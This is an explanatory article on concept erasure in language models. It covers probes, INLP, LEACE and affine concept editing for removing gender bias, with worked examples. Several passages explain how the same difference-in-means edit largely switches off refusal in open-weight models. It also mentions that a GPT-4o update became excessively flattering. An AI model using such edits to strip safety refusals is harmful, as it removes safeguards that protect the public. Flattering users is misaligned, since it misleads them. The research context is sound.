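# Concept erasure in language models: reducing bias and removing refusal

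## What concepts, erasure and refusal mean in a language model

Concept erasure edits a neural network's internal calculations to remove a chosen concept, such as gender. It began as a tool for fairness and research. A system that screens job applicants cannot favour men if nothing in its calculations distinguishes men from women, and researchers can remove a concept from a network to see what changes. More recently, researchers have applied much the same algebra to refusal, a chatbot's trained behaviour of declining to help with dangerous requests, and found that it can largely switch refusal off. Both uses depend on the same account of what happens inside a language model.

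### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces text by predicting one token at a time. It processes the tokens through a series of layers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert survey of the field, describes each layer as a set of simple processing units, or neurons, linked to the next layer by connections of varying strength. These connection strengths are the model's weights. Training adjusts them, and afterwards they stay the same whatever a user types.

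Activations change with the text. A token's activation at a given layer is the list of numbers the network computes for it there, and in a current model that list has thousands of numbers. The word "bank" enters the first layer with the same list in every sentence, but a few layers later its activation after "river" differs from its activation after "savings", because the layers have mixed in information from the earlier words. At the end, the network converts the latest token's activation into a probability for every possible next token. Anything in the text that affects the answer must do so through the activations, so they are a natural place to intervene.

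### Concepts as directions

Just as two numbers fix a point on a map, four thousand numbers fix a point in a space of four thousand dimensions. Nobody can picture such a space, but distance and direction still make sense in it. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that inputs with similar features lie near one another in this space. In a trained network, many of the directions correspond to features of the input, and how far a point lies along one of them serves as a score for that feature.

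Gender is the standard example. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, go back to a 2013 finding by Mikolov and colleagues about the vectors (lists of numbers) that an early language model assigned to words:

emb("king") − emb("queen") ≈ emb("man") − emb("woman")

Here emb(x) is the vector for the word x. If the relation holds, adding a single "gender vector" to the vector for a male word, such as "king", gives a vector close to the one for its female counterpart, "queen".

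The linear representation hypothesis extends this to concepts in general. In the form that Elhage and colleagues popularized in 2022, the hypothesis is that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee and colleagues counted two new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2022 and 447 in 2025.

The hypothesis is false as a claim about every feature. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle, which suits their repeating order, and some recurrent networks (an older design that reads text strictly in sequence) store a token's position in concentric shells. These counterexamples don't refute the weaker claim that *some* features lie along directions, but Lee and colleagues object that almost nothing could, since a defender can always reply that the claim doesn't cover a given counterexample. They want each claim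 to specify a model, a place inside it, a feature and a dataset.

Anyone who plans to remove a concept needs to know exactly what it is. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment in which Nanda and colleagues studied a small network that had learned the board game Othello. When they used a linear method to read off whether each piece was black or white, they got 62 to 75% right. Accuracy rose to 99% when they read off whether each piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, because the network represented the pieces in those terms.

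Researchers have also meant different things by "gender". One group studied it as the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen", and another as the bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question". The two may not share a direction, so an edit that removes one could leave the other in place. Vector arithmetic also solves analogies inconsistently. GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger one.

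### Reading a concept and using it

Researchers check whether activations carry a concept by training a probe. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) defines a probe as a classifier that predicts a concept from another model's hidden representations. To build one for gender, a researcher collects texts, labels each as about a man or a woman, runs them through the language model and records the activations at some layer. The researcher then trains the classifier to predict the labels from the activations alone and tests it on texts not used in training.

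The simplest probe is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned coefficient, adds the results and a constant, and uses the total to predict the concept. The coefficients form a vector, so a successful linear probe also gives a direction for the concept. The method works equally well for other concepts. *I Predict Therefore I Am* (2025) gives the example of using an activation to predict how likely the model's output is to be in French.

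Refusal can also be read from a model's hidden states. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes a linear probe that uses them to predict whether the model will refuse a harmful request. However, the training examples of refusal came from harmful prompts and those of non-refusal from harmless ones, so a probe could score well mostly by detecting harmful subject matter.

This is a general weakness of probes, because they find correlations. Sharkey and colleagues stress that a probe can succeed on activations that have no causal connection to the model's output. Suppose a model is ranking CVs and a probe recovers each applicant's gender from its activations almost perfectly. The model may be ranking women lower, or it may equally have encoded the first name along with everything else on the page and not used it in the ranking. Lee and colleagues distinguish the *formation* of a representation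 from its *use*, and complain that the literature often conflates the two.

To test whether a model uses a concept encoded in its activations, researchers have to change those activations and see whether the output changes. Erasure is one way to do this, and Sharkey and colleagues list it among the causal methods that go beyond probing.

### What erasure means, and what it does not

Concept erasure means editing a model's representations so that a given class of predictors can no longer recover a chosen concept from them. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind one of the main methods, names two purposes. The first is fairness, such as stopping a classifier from using gender or race. The second is interpretability, where researchers remove a concept to observe the effect.

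They argue that erasure should work because a model's output can depend on a concept only if its hidden states carry information about that concept. If that information is removed, the model can't use it. But hidden states can also carry information that the model doesn't use, as the CV example shows, so finding a concept there doesn't prove that the output depends on it.

Belrose and colleagues call a concept *guarded* when no predictor in a chosen class can predict it from the activations better than a constant guess, which is the same for every activation. If the class is linear predictors, this is called linear guardedness. It does not rule out the model still using the concept, because the layers after an edit are nonlinear and could in principle pick up a trace that every linear probe misses. Belrose and colleagues point to evidence that networks mostly store features in linear form,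 so linear erasure may often be enough in practice, but this needs to be tested for each model and concept.

Three other activities go by similar names, and it is easy to confuse them with this one.

**Deleting training data.** Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, gives people a right to have companies erase their personal data. Since around 2016, researchers have looked for ways to extend that right to trained models, under the name "machine unlearning". In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out that an engineer can't delete data from a model the way they would delete a row from a database. The dependable method is to remove the data from the training set and train a new model, which is very expensive. Even that removes only particular items. A developer who discards every copyrighted picture of Spiderman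 may still end up with a model that can draw him, because the model generalises from the rest of its training data. Concept erasure targets a general pattern and leaves the training data alone, so it doesn't help a person who wants their records deleted.

**Unlearning facts** means making a model lose its knowledge of a subject. *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024) describes a method that retrains a model to do badly on questions about hazardous biology and cyberattacks while keeping its scores on other subjects. In that title, "concept" means a body of knowledge, but when the aim is to reduce bias or remove refusal, it means an attribute that varies between inputs, such as whether a biography describes a woman.

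**Removing content from image generators.** Research on image generators also uses the term "concept erasure", but there the goal is to stop a model from producing pictures of something. The targets range from Pikachu and Elon Musk to themes like violence, and *Prototype-Guided Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that existing methods handle specific targets far better than broad ones. Researchers judge success by the pictures a model produces, which can mislead because the model may still be able to produce the concept. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish methods that steer a model away from a concept from methods that destroy its ability to produce it. With one of the methods they tested, the erased objects and styles appeared in only 4.4% of images from ordinary prompts, but in 71.2% when they searched for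 inputs that would bring the concept back.

### How a model comes to refuse

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two main stages in building a language model. Pre-training on an enormous amount of text produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training then shapes how that model behaves, and refusal comes mainly from this stage.

Part of post-training is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. For each example, training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of the desired answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If some of the examples pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, the model learns to refuse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues in which making refusals about 5% of the examples was often enough to get safe answers to about 95% of harmful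 prompts. Reinforcement learning usually follows. The model produces answers, people or an automatic grader score them, and training favours the answers that scored well.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI for years trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on the intent a request seemed to reveal. This made their behavior brittle. For example, OpenAI's o3 model answered a technical question in neutral wording but refused a request for the same information when the wording sounded more sinister. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to scoring the answer itself, multiplying a safety score by a helpfulness score, each between 0 and 1. An unsafe answer therefore scores zero however useful it is, and a safe partial answer can score higher than a flat refusal.

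The older, binary kind of refusal is the natural target for erasure because a single direction can represent a property with two values. But the mechanism behind refusal can differ between models. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) applied three post-training methods to three open models of eight or nine billion parameters, and found that the method changed how the model computed refusal internally. None of the methods achieved all three of the study's goals: refusal that did not depend on a few fragile components, no loss of general ability, and behaviour that small edits could still correct.

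This kind of safety training also leaves most of a model's knowledge intact. Models acquire most of what they know in pre-training, and it is hard to remove afterwards. Someone who removes refusal therefore does not need to teach the model anything harmful, because the model probably still has whatever it learned about dangerous subjects in pre-training.

### Who can edit activations

Editing an activation requires access to it while the model is running. Most users of a commercial model don't have that access, because they send text to the developer's servers and get only text back. Only the developer can edit the activations, unless it offers outsiders a way to do so.

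Open-weight models remove that barrier. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model, and inspect or change any of its activations. (Open weights do not always mean open source, which also covers things like the training data and code.) Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that such models allow more open research and testing, but that people can also modify them arbitrarily, use them without oversight and spread them irreversibly. They contrast two OpenAI models. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

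Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best of these models trail the frontier by six to twelve months, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* puts the gap at "only several months".

### One edit, two uses

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines dual-use research as research that has beneficial applications but could also be misused to cause harm. Biology is the usual example, because research that helps cure a disease can also help spread one. Yuan and colleagues also use the term for individual requests that look legitimate but could cause harm if answered in enough detail. Concept erasure is dual-use in the first sense, and its recent history shows that its beneficial and harmful uses differ little.

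Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose introduced affine concept editing in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (November 2024). The method sets the component of an activation along a chosen direction to a chosen reference value. They presented it as a way to make models refuse or comply at will, and tried it on ten open-weight models. Belrose had earlier led the work on LEACE, whose stated aims were fairness and interpretability.

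Seven months later, Karvonen and Marks (2025) brought the method back to fairness in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using affine concept editing to reduce race and gender bias in language models' hiring decisions. They found bias in both commercial and open models, but edited only the open ones, whose activations they could access. Both teams estimated their directions in essentially the same way, by difference in means, which is the average activation for one group of inputs minus the average for a contrasting group. Marshall and colleagues compared requests that a model refuses with requests that it accepts, while Karvonen and Marks compared texts that differed in the race or gender of the person described.

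## How linear erasure works

Karvonen and Marks could use the same edit as Marshall and colleagues because researchers had already spent years on the narrower problem of what to remove from a vector so that no linear predictor can recover gender from it. The early methods removed too little or too much. A 2023 theorem explains why they did, and why the difference in means is the right thing to remove.

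### Projecting out a gender direction

All the methods rely on projection. Take a vector x and a direction g, written as a vector of length 1. The dot product g·x (multiply the two vectors number by number and add up the results) measures how far x extends along g. Subtracting that much of g leaves a vector with no component along g:

x′ = x − (g·x)g

The result is the vector closest to x among all those at right angles to g. These vectors form the orthogonal complement of g, and the operation is an orthogonal projection onto it.

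Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, applied this to word vectors of 300 numbers each, which a program called word2vec had learned from Google News articles. The title is an analogy that the vectors produced. Finding g was harder than doing the projection. Gender isn't a cleanly separable part of each word, so "grandmother" minus "grandfather" points in a different direction from "gal" minus "guy", and a single pair isn't enough to find g. This is partly because words have other meanings. "Grandfather", for example, is also a verb used of regulations. They therefore took ten pairs, including she/he and mother/father, and used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction accounted for most of the variation among the ten differences, and they used it as g.

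Bolukbasi and colleagues projected the gender direction g out of words that ought to be neutral, such as "nurse", and rescaled the results to length 1. Words like "mother" kept their gender. A further step moved the two members of a pair, such as "grandmother" and "grandfather", to equal distances from every neutral word. This required centring each pair first, because zero was not always halfway between the two words along g. For example, "male" and "female" both lay on the female side of zero, with "female" farther out. Activations in language models have the same problem, which is the reason for affine concept editing.

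The projection left most of the gender information in place. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) repeated the projection on GloVe vectors in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, removing one to ten principal components. A linear classifier could still tell male-associated words from female-associated ones about as well as before.

### Removing what a classifier finds

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, had already replaced the hand-picked word pairs with trained classifiers. Their method is iterative nullspace projection, or INLP:

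1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors. Its coefficients form a vector w.
2. Project w out of every vector. That classifier now gives the same output for all of them.
3. Train a new classifier on the projected vectors, project out its direction too, and repeat until no new classifier beats guessing the more common label.

A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors for which its weighted sum is zero. Each round removes one more dimension. On GloVe vectors for the most male- and female-associated words, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds, but a small nonlinear network still reached 85%.

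A toy dataset shows why one round isn't enough. It is an example from the appendix of *LEACE* with the axes swapped. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, x1 and x2, and there are four people:

- women at (2, 1) and (0, −1)
- men at (0, 1) and (−2, −1)

x2 alone doesn't help predict gender, because each group has one person at 1 and one at −1. But x1 − x2 is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so a classifier that computes this difference is always right.

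INLP removes that classifier's direction, which is (1, −1). All four people now lie on a diagonal line, with the women at (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) and the men at (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5). The women are still farther up the line on average, and a cut-off at (1, 1) classifies three of the four people correctly. So INLP needs another round, which removes the only direction left and puts everyone at (0, 0), erasing all other information along with gender.

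The direction a classifier uses is generally not the direction along which the group averages differ. The women average (1, 0) and the men (−1, 0), so the averages differ only in x1. The classifier also used x2, to cancel the variation in x1 unrelated to gender.

Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues treated erasure as a game between two players. A predictor chooses coefficients θ to make its error as small as possible, while an opponent chooses a projection P, removing at most k directions, to make that error as large as possible:

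min over θ, max over P, of the sum of loss(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

Here xₙ is the nth vector and yₙ is its gender label. INLP optimizes only the predictor in this game, then removes the direction the predictor used. Ravfogel and colleagues solved the full game exactly for linear regression. Their solution removes the direction of the covariance between the vectors and the labels, which usually differs from the direction of the regression coefficients. In the toy data, the covariance points along (1, 0) and the coefficients point along (1, −1).

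They found no exact solution for classification. Searching for the best projection is difficult because an average of two projections is usually not a projection, which leaves gaps in the search space. Their method, R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), fills the gaps by allowing the averages, then alternates small improvements for each player. On the GloVe vectors, removing a single direction cut a linear classifier's accuracy to almost 50%, a level INLP had not reached after removing 20.

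R-LACE removed the linearly readable part of gender by erasing a single direction, which undercut the 2020 INLP paper's conclusion that gender is spread over dozens to hundreds of directions. INLP had needed that many because of how it chose them. Nonlinear classifiers could still recover gender with over 90% accuracy after R-LACE, so much of the information about gender remained outside that direction.

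Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, reached a similar result without a game. They subtracted the average male vector from the average female one and projected out the difference. This single projection achieved what took INLP 10 to 15 rounds. INLP still scored better on some tests, including two of three that measure stereotyped associations between words. But when they followed their projection with *random* ones, those scores improved by as much. INLP's extra rounds seem to have helped by disturbing the vectors in general, so its better scores are a poor reason to prefer it.

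### Why equal means are enough

The *LEACE* paper explains why the difference in means works. Belrose and colleagues proved that three statements are equivalent:

- The vectors linearly guard the concept.
- Every class has the same mean vector.
- Every coordinate of the vectors has zero covariance with the label.

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to be above their averages at the same time. The link between the last two statements is a line of arithmetic. If the label z is 1 for women and 0 for men, then

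Cov(xᵢ, z) = (share of women) × (women's mean of xᵢ − overall mean of xᵢ)

This is zero exactly when the women's mean equals the overall mean, in which case the men's mean does too.

When every class has the same mean, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, however it is trained. The proof works for any *convex* loss, meaning a penalty for prediction errors whose graph never bends downward. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, are both convex. Let the predictor's output be b + w·x.

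1. Consider the women alone. With a convex loss, the average penalty is at least as large as the penalty for the average output. (This is Jensen's inequality. If the right answer is 1 and the outputs are 0 and 2, the average squared error is 1, but the average output is exactly right.)
2. Because the predictor is linear, its average output for women is b + w·(the women's mean).
3. The same reasoning applies to the men. If both groups have the same mean m, the average output is the same number for both, c = b + w·m.
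4. The predictor's total loss is therefore at least the loss from guessing c for everybody. That is a constant guess, so it can do no better than the best constant guess.

These steps hold for any b and w, so training a new linear predictor after the edit doesn't help. Conversely, if the means differ, a linear predictor with a small weight along their difference has lower cross-entropy than every constant guess.

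The theorem concerns loss, and a predictor with a high loss can still classify most people correctly. Suppose nine women have the value 1, a tenth woman has −9, and ten men have 0. Both means are 0, so the theorem applies, yet a cut-off at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 people correctly. Haghighatkhah and colleagues, who counted misclassifications, recognised that outliers could undermine a method based on means. They also designed a version based on a multidimensional median, but it was too slow to compute for long vectors, and they recommended the means for practical use.

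The theorem also covers only linear predictors. If half the women have the value −1, the other half have 1, and all the men have 0, then the two groups' means are equal, but squaring the value reveals everyone's gender.

The means are averages over a whole dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues warned in 2020 that a linear classifier might fail to recover gender across a whole collection of biographies but still recover it among the nurses. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) therefore calls the usual condition *global* linear guardedness, and contrasts it with a condition that must hold within each class of the task. Fairness measures often compare men and women in the same profession, so an edit can satisfy the theorem and still leave a gap on those measures.

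### LEACE, the smallest sufficient edit

Many edits make the means equal. Replacing every vector with zero does it. LEACE considers all affine edits, which multiply a vector by a matrix and add a constant, and picks the one that achieves linear guardedness while moving the vectors the least, measured by average squared distance. Belrose and colleagues derived a formula for it:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

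Here μ is the mean of all the vectors. Reading from right to left, the formula subtracts the mean and then does three things.

Activations usually vary more in some directions than in others, and their coordinates are correlated. **Whitening** multiplies them by a matrix W that rescales and mixes the coordinates so that each has variance 1 and no two are correlated, which makes the variance equal in every direction. W is the inverse square root of the covariance matrix Σ, which contains the covariance between every pair of coordinates.

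The projection P keeps only the component of the whitened vector that covaries with the labels. For a concept with two classes, this is the component along the difference between the whitened class means.

**Unwhitening.** W⁺ undoes the whitening and returns that component to the original coordinates. LEACE then subtracts it from x.

For a single label, the three steps collapse into one expression, which *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) gives as

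r(x) = x − σσᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / (σᵀΣ⁻¹σ)

where σ lists the covariance of each coordinate with the label, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

The toy data have mean zero and this covariance matrix:

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

x1 has variance 2, x2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Whitening moves the woman at (2, 1) to about (1.34, 0.45). The component of that point along the whitened difference in means is about (0.89, −0.45), which unwhitening turns into (1, 0). Subtracting (1, 0) from (2, 1) leaves (1, 1). The same calculation sends any point (x1, x2) to (x2, x2), whereas orthogonal projection along the difference in means sends it to (0, x2).

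| | Original | INLP, two rounds | Orthogonal projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Woman | (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Man | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Man | (−2, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared distance moved | | 3 | 2 | 1 |

All three edits remove gender completely here, since the women and men end up on the same points. LEACE moves the points the least because x1 and x2 are correlated. It replaces x1 with the best available estimate, which is based on x2 and so contains no information about gender. Orthogonal projection sets x1 to 0 instead.

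LEACE projects points at a slant, which can change them less than orthogonal projection does. This is possible because linear guardedness determines only which direction must be removed, not which line or plane the edited points must lie on. Earlier researchers had assumed that orthogonal projection must be the gentlest edit because it moves each point to the nearest place on a given line or plane, but that holds only when the line or plane is fixed in advance.

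In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) proved that any two projections that erase the same directions lead to identical predictions if a new linear classifier is trained on the edited vectors without regularization (a penalty on large coefficients). In the table, for example, the last two columns both contain only x2, and a new classifier can adjust to either layout. A layer that isn't retrained can't adjust. If it reads x1, it gets 0 after orthogonal projection and a reasonable estimate after LEACE. Retraining a large language model is usually impractical, so the size of the edit matters there.

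A small edit can still damage the information a task needs. In a system that screens CVs, profession and gender are correlated, so erasing gender weakens the signal for profession. Holstege and colleagues designed a variant, SPLICE, that erases the concept while leaving the vectors' covariance with a chosen task label unchanged. Because of this extra condition, SPLICE moves the vectors at least as far as LEACE does.

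An orthogonal projection never lengthens a centred vector, but LEACE's slanted projection can, as it does when it moves the man from (0, 1) to (1, 1). This caused a problem when Belrose and colleagues edited every layer of a network, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. They fitted LEACE at the first layer, passed the edited activations to the next, and repeated this through the last layer. In some models the activations grew until the computation failed. They fixed this by mixing in just enough orthogonal projection to keep the total variance from rising. The mixture still achieves linear guardedness because both projections do.

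A concept erased at one layer can reappear later in the network, which is a good reason to edit more than one layer. In the astronomy study, researchers erased a concept at one point, but after one more attention step, which combines information across tokens, a linear probe could read the concept almost as well as without the erasure. The edit had removed the linear trace but left information from which the network could rebuild it.

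### Directional ablation and the reference point

Much of the recent work on language models uses a simpler edit than LEACE. Directional ablation is Bolukbasi's projection with the direction taken from a difference in means:

x′ = x − (u·x)u

Here u is the difference in means scaled to length 1. Subtracting twice as much, 2(u·x)u, reverses the component instead of removing it, which can swap one concept for its opposite. In *MidSteer*, Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) proved that directional ablation is a special case of LEACE. The two are the same when the activations have mean zero, variance 1 in every coordinate and no correlations. Activations in a real network rarely meet these conditions. Without whitening, the edit is larger than it needs to be, as in the toy data, and ignoring the mean can do more harm.

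The problem lies in what zero stands for. Directional ablation splits an activation into a part along u and a part at right angles to it, then sets the part along u to zero. This treats the zero vector as the place where the concept is absent. Marshall and colleagues object that nothing justifies the assumption, and that typical activations are often far from zero. They measure from a reference point v₀ instead. Write the activation as the reference point plus a displacement:

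x = v₀ + (x − v₀)

Now remove the component along u from the displacement only:

x′ = v₀ + (x − v₀) − (u·(x − v₀))u

Multiplying out and cancelling gives affine concept editing:

x′ = x − (u·x)u + (u·v₀)u

So the method is directional ablation with a constant added back. Of the reference point, only the component along u makes any difference.

Suppose the women's activations at some layer average (5, 2) and the men's average (3, 2). The means differ only along the first axis, so the unit vector u along that difference is (1, 0). If one woman's activation is (5.4, 2.3), directional ablation sets its first coordinate to 0, giving (0, 2.3). Editing to the midpoint of the two means, (4, 2), sets the first coordinate to 4 instead, giving (4, 2.3).

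Both edits erase gender equally well by the theorem's standard, because each gives every person the same first coordinate, and adding a constant to everyone doesn't change any covariance. But the group means are only 2 apart, and directional ablation moves the activation to a point 3 away from the nearer mean. The later layers learned to process activations like (4, 2.3) and may never have received one like (0, 2.3) in training. LEACE avoids this problem by subtracting the overall mean before projecting, which keeps the average activation unchanged.

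The choice of reference point depends on the purpose. Marshall and colleagues wanted to control a behaviour, so they used the mean of the examples without it and added an adjustable multiple of the difference in means. A multiple of 0 gives the average level of the group without the behaviour, and a multiple of 1 gives the average level of the group with it. If men were the reference group, a multiple of 0 would move the woman's activation to (3, 2.3), giving her a typical man's value. That would be an odd way to make a model neutral about gender, and Karvonen and Marks used the midpoint instead.

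In preliminary tests, Karvonen and Marks also tried zeroing. It worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B, but it damaged Gemma-3 models so badly that they stopped giving valid answers. The researchers suspect that Gemma-3's exceptionally large activations caused this. Their explanation is consistent with the geometry, since zeroing moves a large component further, but they didn't test it directly.

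Karvonen and Marks also divide each coordinate of the difference in means by that coordinate's standard deviation before scaling the result to length 1. They call this whitening, although it ignores correlations between coordinates, and they found that it reduced the damage to Gemma-3's general ability. With this change, the edit is no longer guaranteed to defeat every linear probe. Suppose two group means differ by (1, 1) and the standard deviations are 1 and 2. The edit then removes the direction (1, 0.5), and the means still differ by (−0.2, 0.4), so a linear probe could still detect some difference between the groups. Karvonen and Marks were trying to change hiring decisions, which an edit can do without defeating every probe, but experiments have to show whether it works.

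### The same algebra for any labels

Gender enters these formulas only through the labels, which determine the group means and the covariances, so the same formulas apply whatever the labels stand for. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) uses LEACE with labels identifying the person each brain recording came from, and the astronomy study uses it to erase spatial extent.

Linear erasure also can't separate a concept from whatever accompanies it in the data. In some of the EEG datasets, each person had one fixed clinical label, so erasing identity also erased the clinical label, because every difference between the clinical groups was also a difference between people. If the labels mark whether a model refuses or accepts a request, the same subtraction removes the component along which refused and accepted requests differ on average.

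## Removing gender from text classifiers

Linear guardedness is a property of vectors, but fairness depends on how a system uses them. To connect the two, researchers usually erase gender from vectors that represent people's biographies, then compare how well a classifier predicts the professions of men and women.

### Predicting a profession from a biography

The biographies come from Bias in Bios, a dataset that De-Arteaga and colleagues introduced in 2019. They are short texts from the web, each labeled with one of 28 professions and a gender, recorded as either male or female. Part of the original dataset is no longer publicly available. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, used a version with 399,423 biographies, about 98% of the total.

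For the *LEACE* paper, Belrose and colleagues ran the biographies through BERT, an early Google language model, and kept one vector per biography from its last layer. They then used logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict the profession from this vector. It computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries for each profession and picks the profession with the highest sum.

The standard fairness measure is the true-positive-rate gap. For nurses, it is the share of female nurses whom the classifier labels as nurses, minus the same share for male nurses. If the classifier recognises 90% of the women and 70% of the men, the gap is 0.2. To combine the professions, researchers take the root mean square:

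overall gap = √((gap₁² + gap₂² + … + gap₂₈²) / 28)

Squaring the gaps stops those in favour of women from cancelling those in favour of men. Researchers also report the correlation, across professions, between the gap and the share of women. When this correlation is high, the classifier favours women more in professions with a larger share of women, so it is especially likely to miss a male nurse or a female surgeon.

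LEACE cut the overall gap from 0.198 to 0.084 and the correlation from 0.867 to 0.392, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when Belrose and colleagues retrained the classifier on the edited vectors, the gap rose to 0.158, undoing about two thirds of the earlier reduction, and accuracy rose only to 78.1%.

The paper's description of the first classifier is ambiguous, but the contrast with retraining suggests that it was trained on the original vectors. If so, 0.084 is the result of applying erasure to a classifier that was already trained, and 0.158 is the result of erasing gender before training. Anyone building a new classifier should expect a result closer to 0.158.

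According to a theorem by Holstege and colleagues, replacing LEACE with a gentler linear edit, plain projection along the difference in means, would leave the same gap after retraining without regularization.

### Why equal averages can leave a gap

Erasure guarantees one kind of fairness, which Belrose and colleagues call statistical parity. Because erasure makes the group means equal, every linear predictor has the same average output for men and women.

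However, the true-positive rate depends on how many people score above a threshold, and the average score doesn't determine how many do. For example, scores of 3 and −3 have the same average as scores of 1 and −1, but only the first pair contains a score above 2.

The guarantee also holds only across the whole dataset, not within each profession. If a profession is more common among women, equal averages overall can even force a difference within it. Suppose that half the women in a dataset and a tenth of the men are nurses, and that everybody else has an average "nurse" score of 0. The average over all women is then half the female nurses' average, and the average over all men is a tenth of the male nurses' average. For these to be equal, male nurses must score five times as high as female nurses on average. (The score could instead differ between the men and women who aren't nurses, but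 it has to differ somewhere if it is any use for finding nurses.)

This probably helps explain why erasure shrinks the gap at all. The original classifier favoured women in professions with many women, and equalising the averages has the opposite effect, which doesn't necessarily stop when the gap reaches zero.

In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) proved a limit on how much the decisions of a two-label classifier, rather than its scores, can differ by gender. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women, and no linear classifier can guess gender with an accuracy more than ε above chance. Then the share of men who receive a given label differs from the share of women who receive it by at most 2ε. For example, if the best linear classifier guesses gender with 52% accuracy, the shares differ by at most four percentage points.

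Even erasing gender this way doesn't give men and women equal true-positive rates. A perfect classifier labels every nurse correctly, so it has no gap between these rates, but it labels far more women than men as nurses if far more nurses are women. Erasure pushes a classifier towards giving each label to equal shares of men and women. The biographies test instead measures the gap in true-positive rates, and the two goals conflict when a profession is mostly female.

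### What linear erasure leaves behind

The main objection to linear erasure is that gender survives in forms that a linear probe can't detect. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods for debiasing word vectors and concluded that they mostly hid the bias. Both methods substantially reduced bias by their designers' own definition, but Gonen and Goldberg could still recover gender from the distances between supposedly neutral words. A projection can put "nurse" and "receptionist" at zero along the gender direction without moving them apart, so a word's neighbours may still reveal its stereotype.

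*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) tested whether kernel classifiers could still predict gender from GloVe word vectors after linear erasure. These classifiers replace the dot product in a linear classifier with a kernel, a function that scores how similar two vectors are. One common kernel squares the dot product, which has the same effect as drawing a straight boundary using the squares and products of the coordinates. That boundary is curved in the original space. Linear classifiers were close to chance on the edited vectors, but the paper's introduction reports over 99% accuracy for a kernel classifier, and its detailed results show up to 98%.

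Ravfogel and colleagues tried to fix this by erasing gender in the kernel's space instead, then training a network to turn the result back into ordinary word vectors. This worked against classifiers with the same kernel and settings, and for polynomial kernels their accuracy at predicting gender fell to 59% on average. But a classifier using a polynomial kernel with different settings still reached 98%, and a small neural network reached 97% whichever kernel they had used for the erasure.

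Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no feasible edit can block every nonlinear classifier from detecting gender without destroying other information, unless someone knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, the vectors could contain gender in encrypted form.

On one test, the gender information that survives erasure made no visible difference to bias. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* also measured whether male and female first names lay closer to the names of scientific or artistic fields. Erasure reduced the strength of this association from 1.56 to about 0.74. Linear erasure did as well as every nonlinear version, even though the nonlinear versions block more kinds of classifier.

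It might also seem that nonlinear traces can't matter when the profession classifier is itself linear. With more than two professions they can, because picking the highest of several scores is a nonlinear step. In *Log-linear Guardedness*, Ravfogel and colleagues give an example that works like this:

- women's vectors lie near (1, 1) and (−1, −1)
- men's vectors lie near (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

Both gender groups average (0, 0), so linear erasure removes nothing. But a linear classifier with four labels can assign one label to each quadrant, and the labels then reveal everyone's gender.

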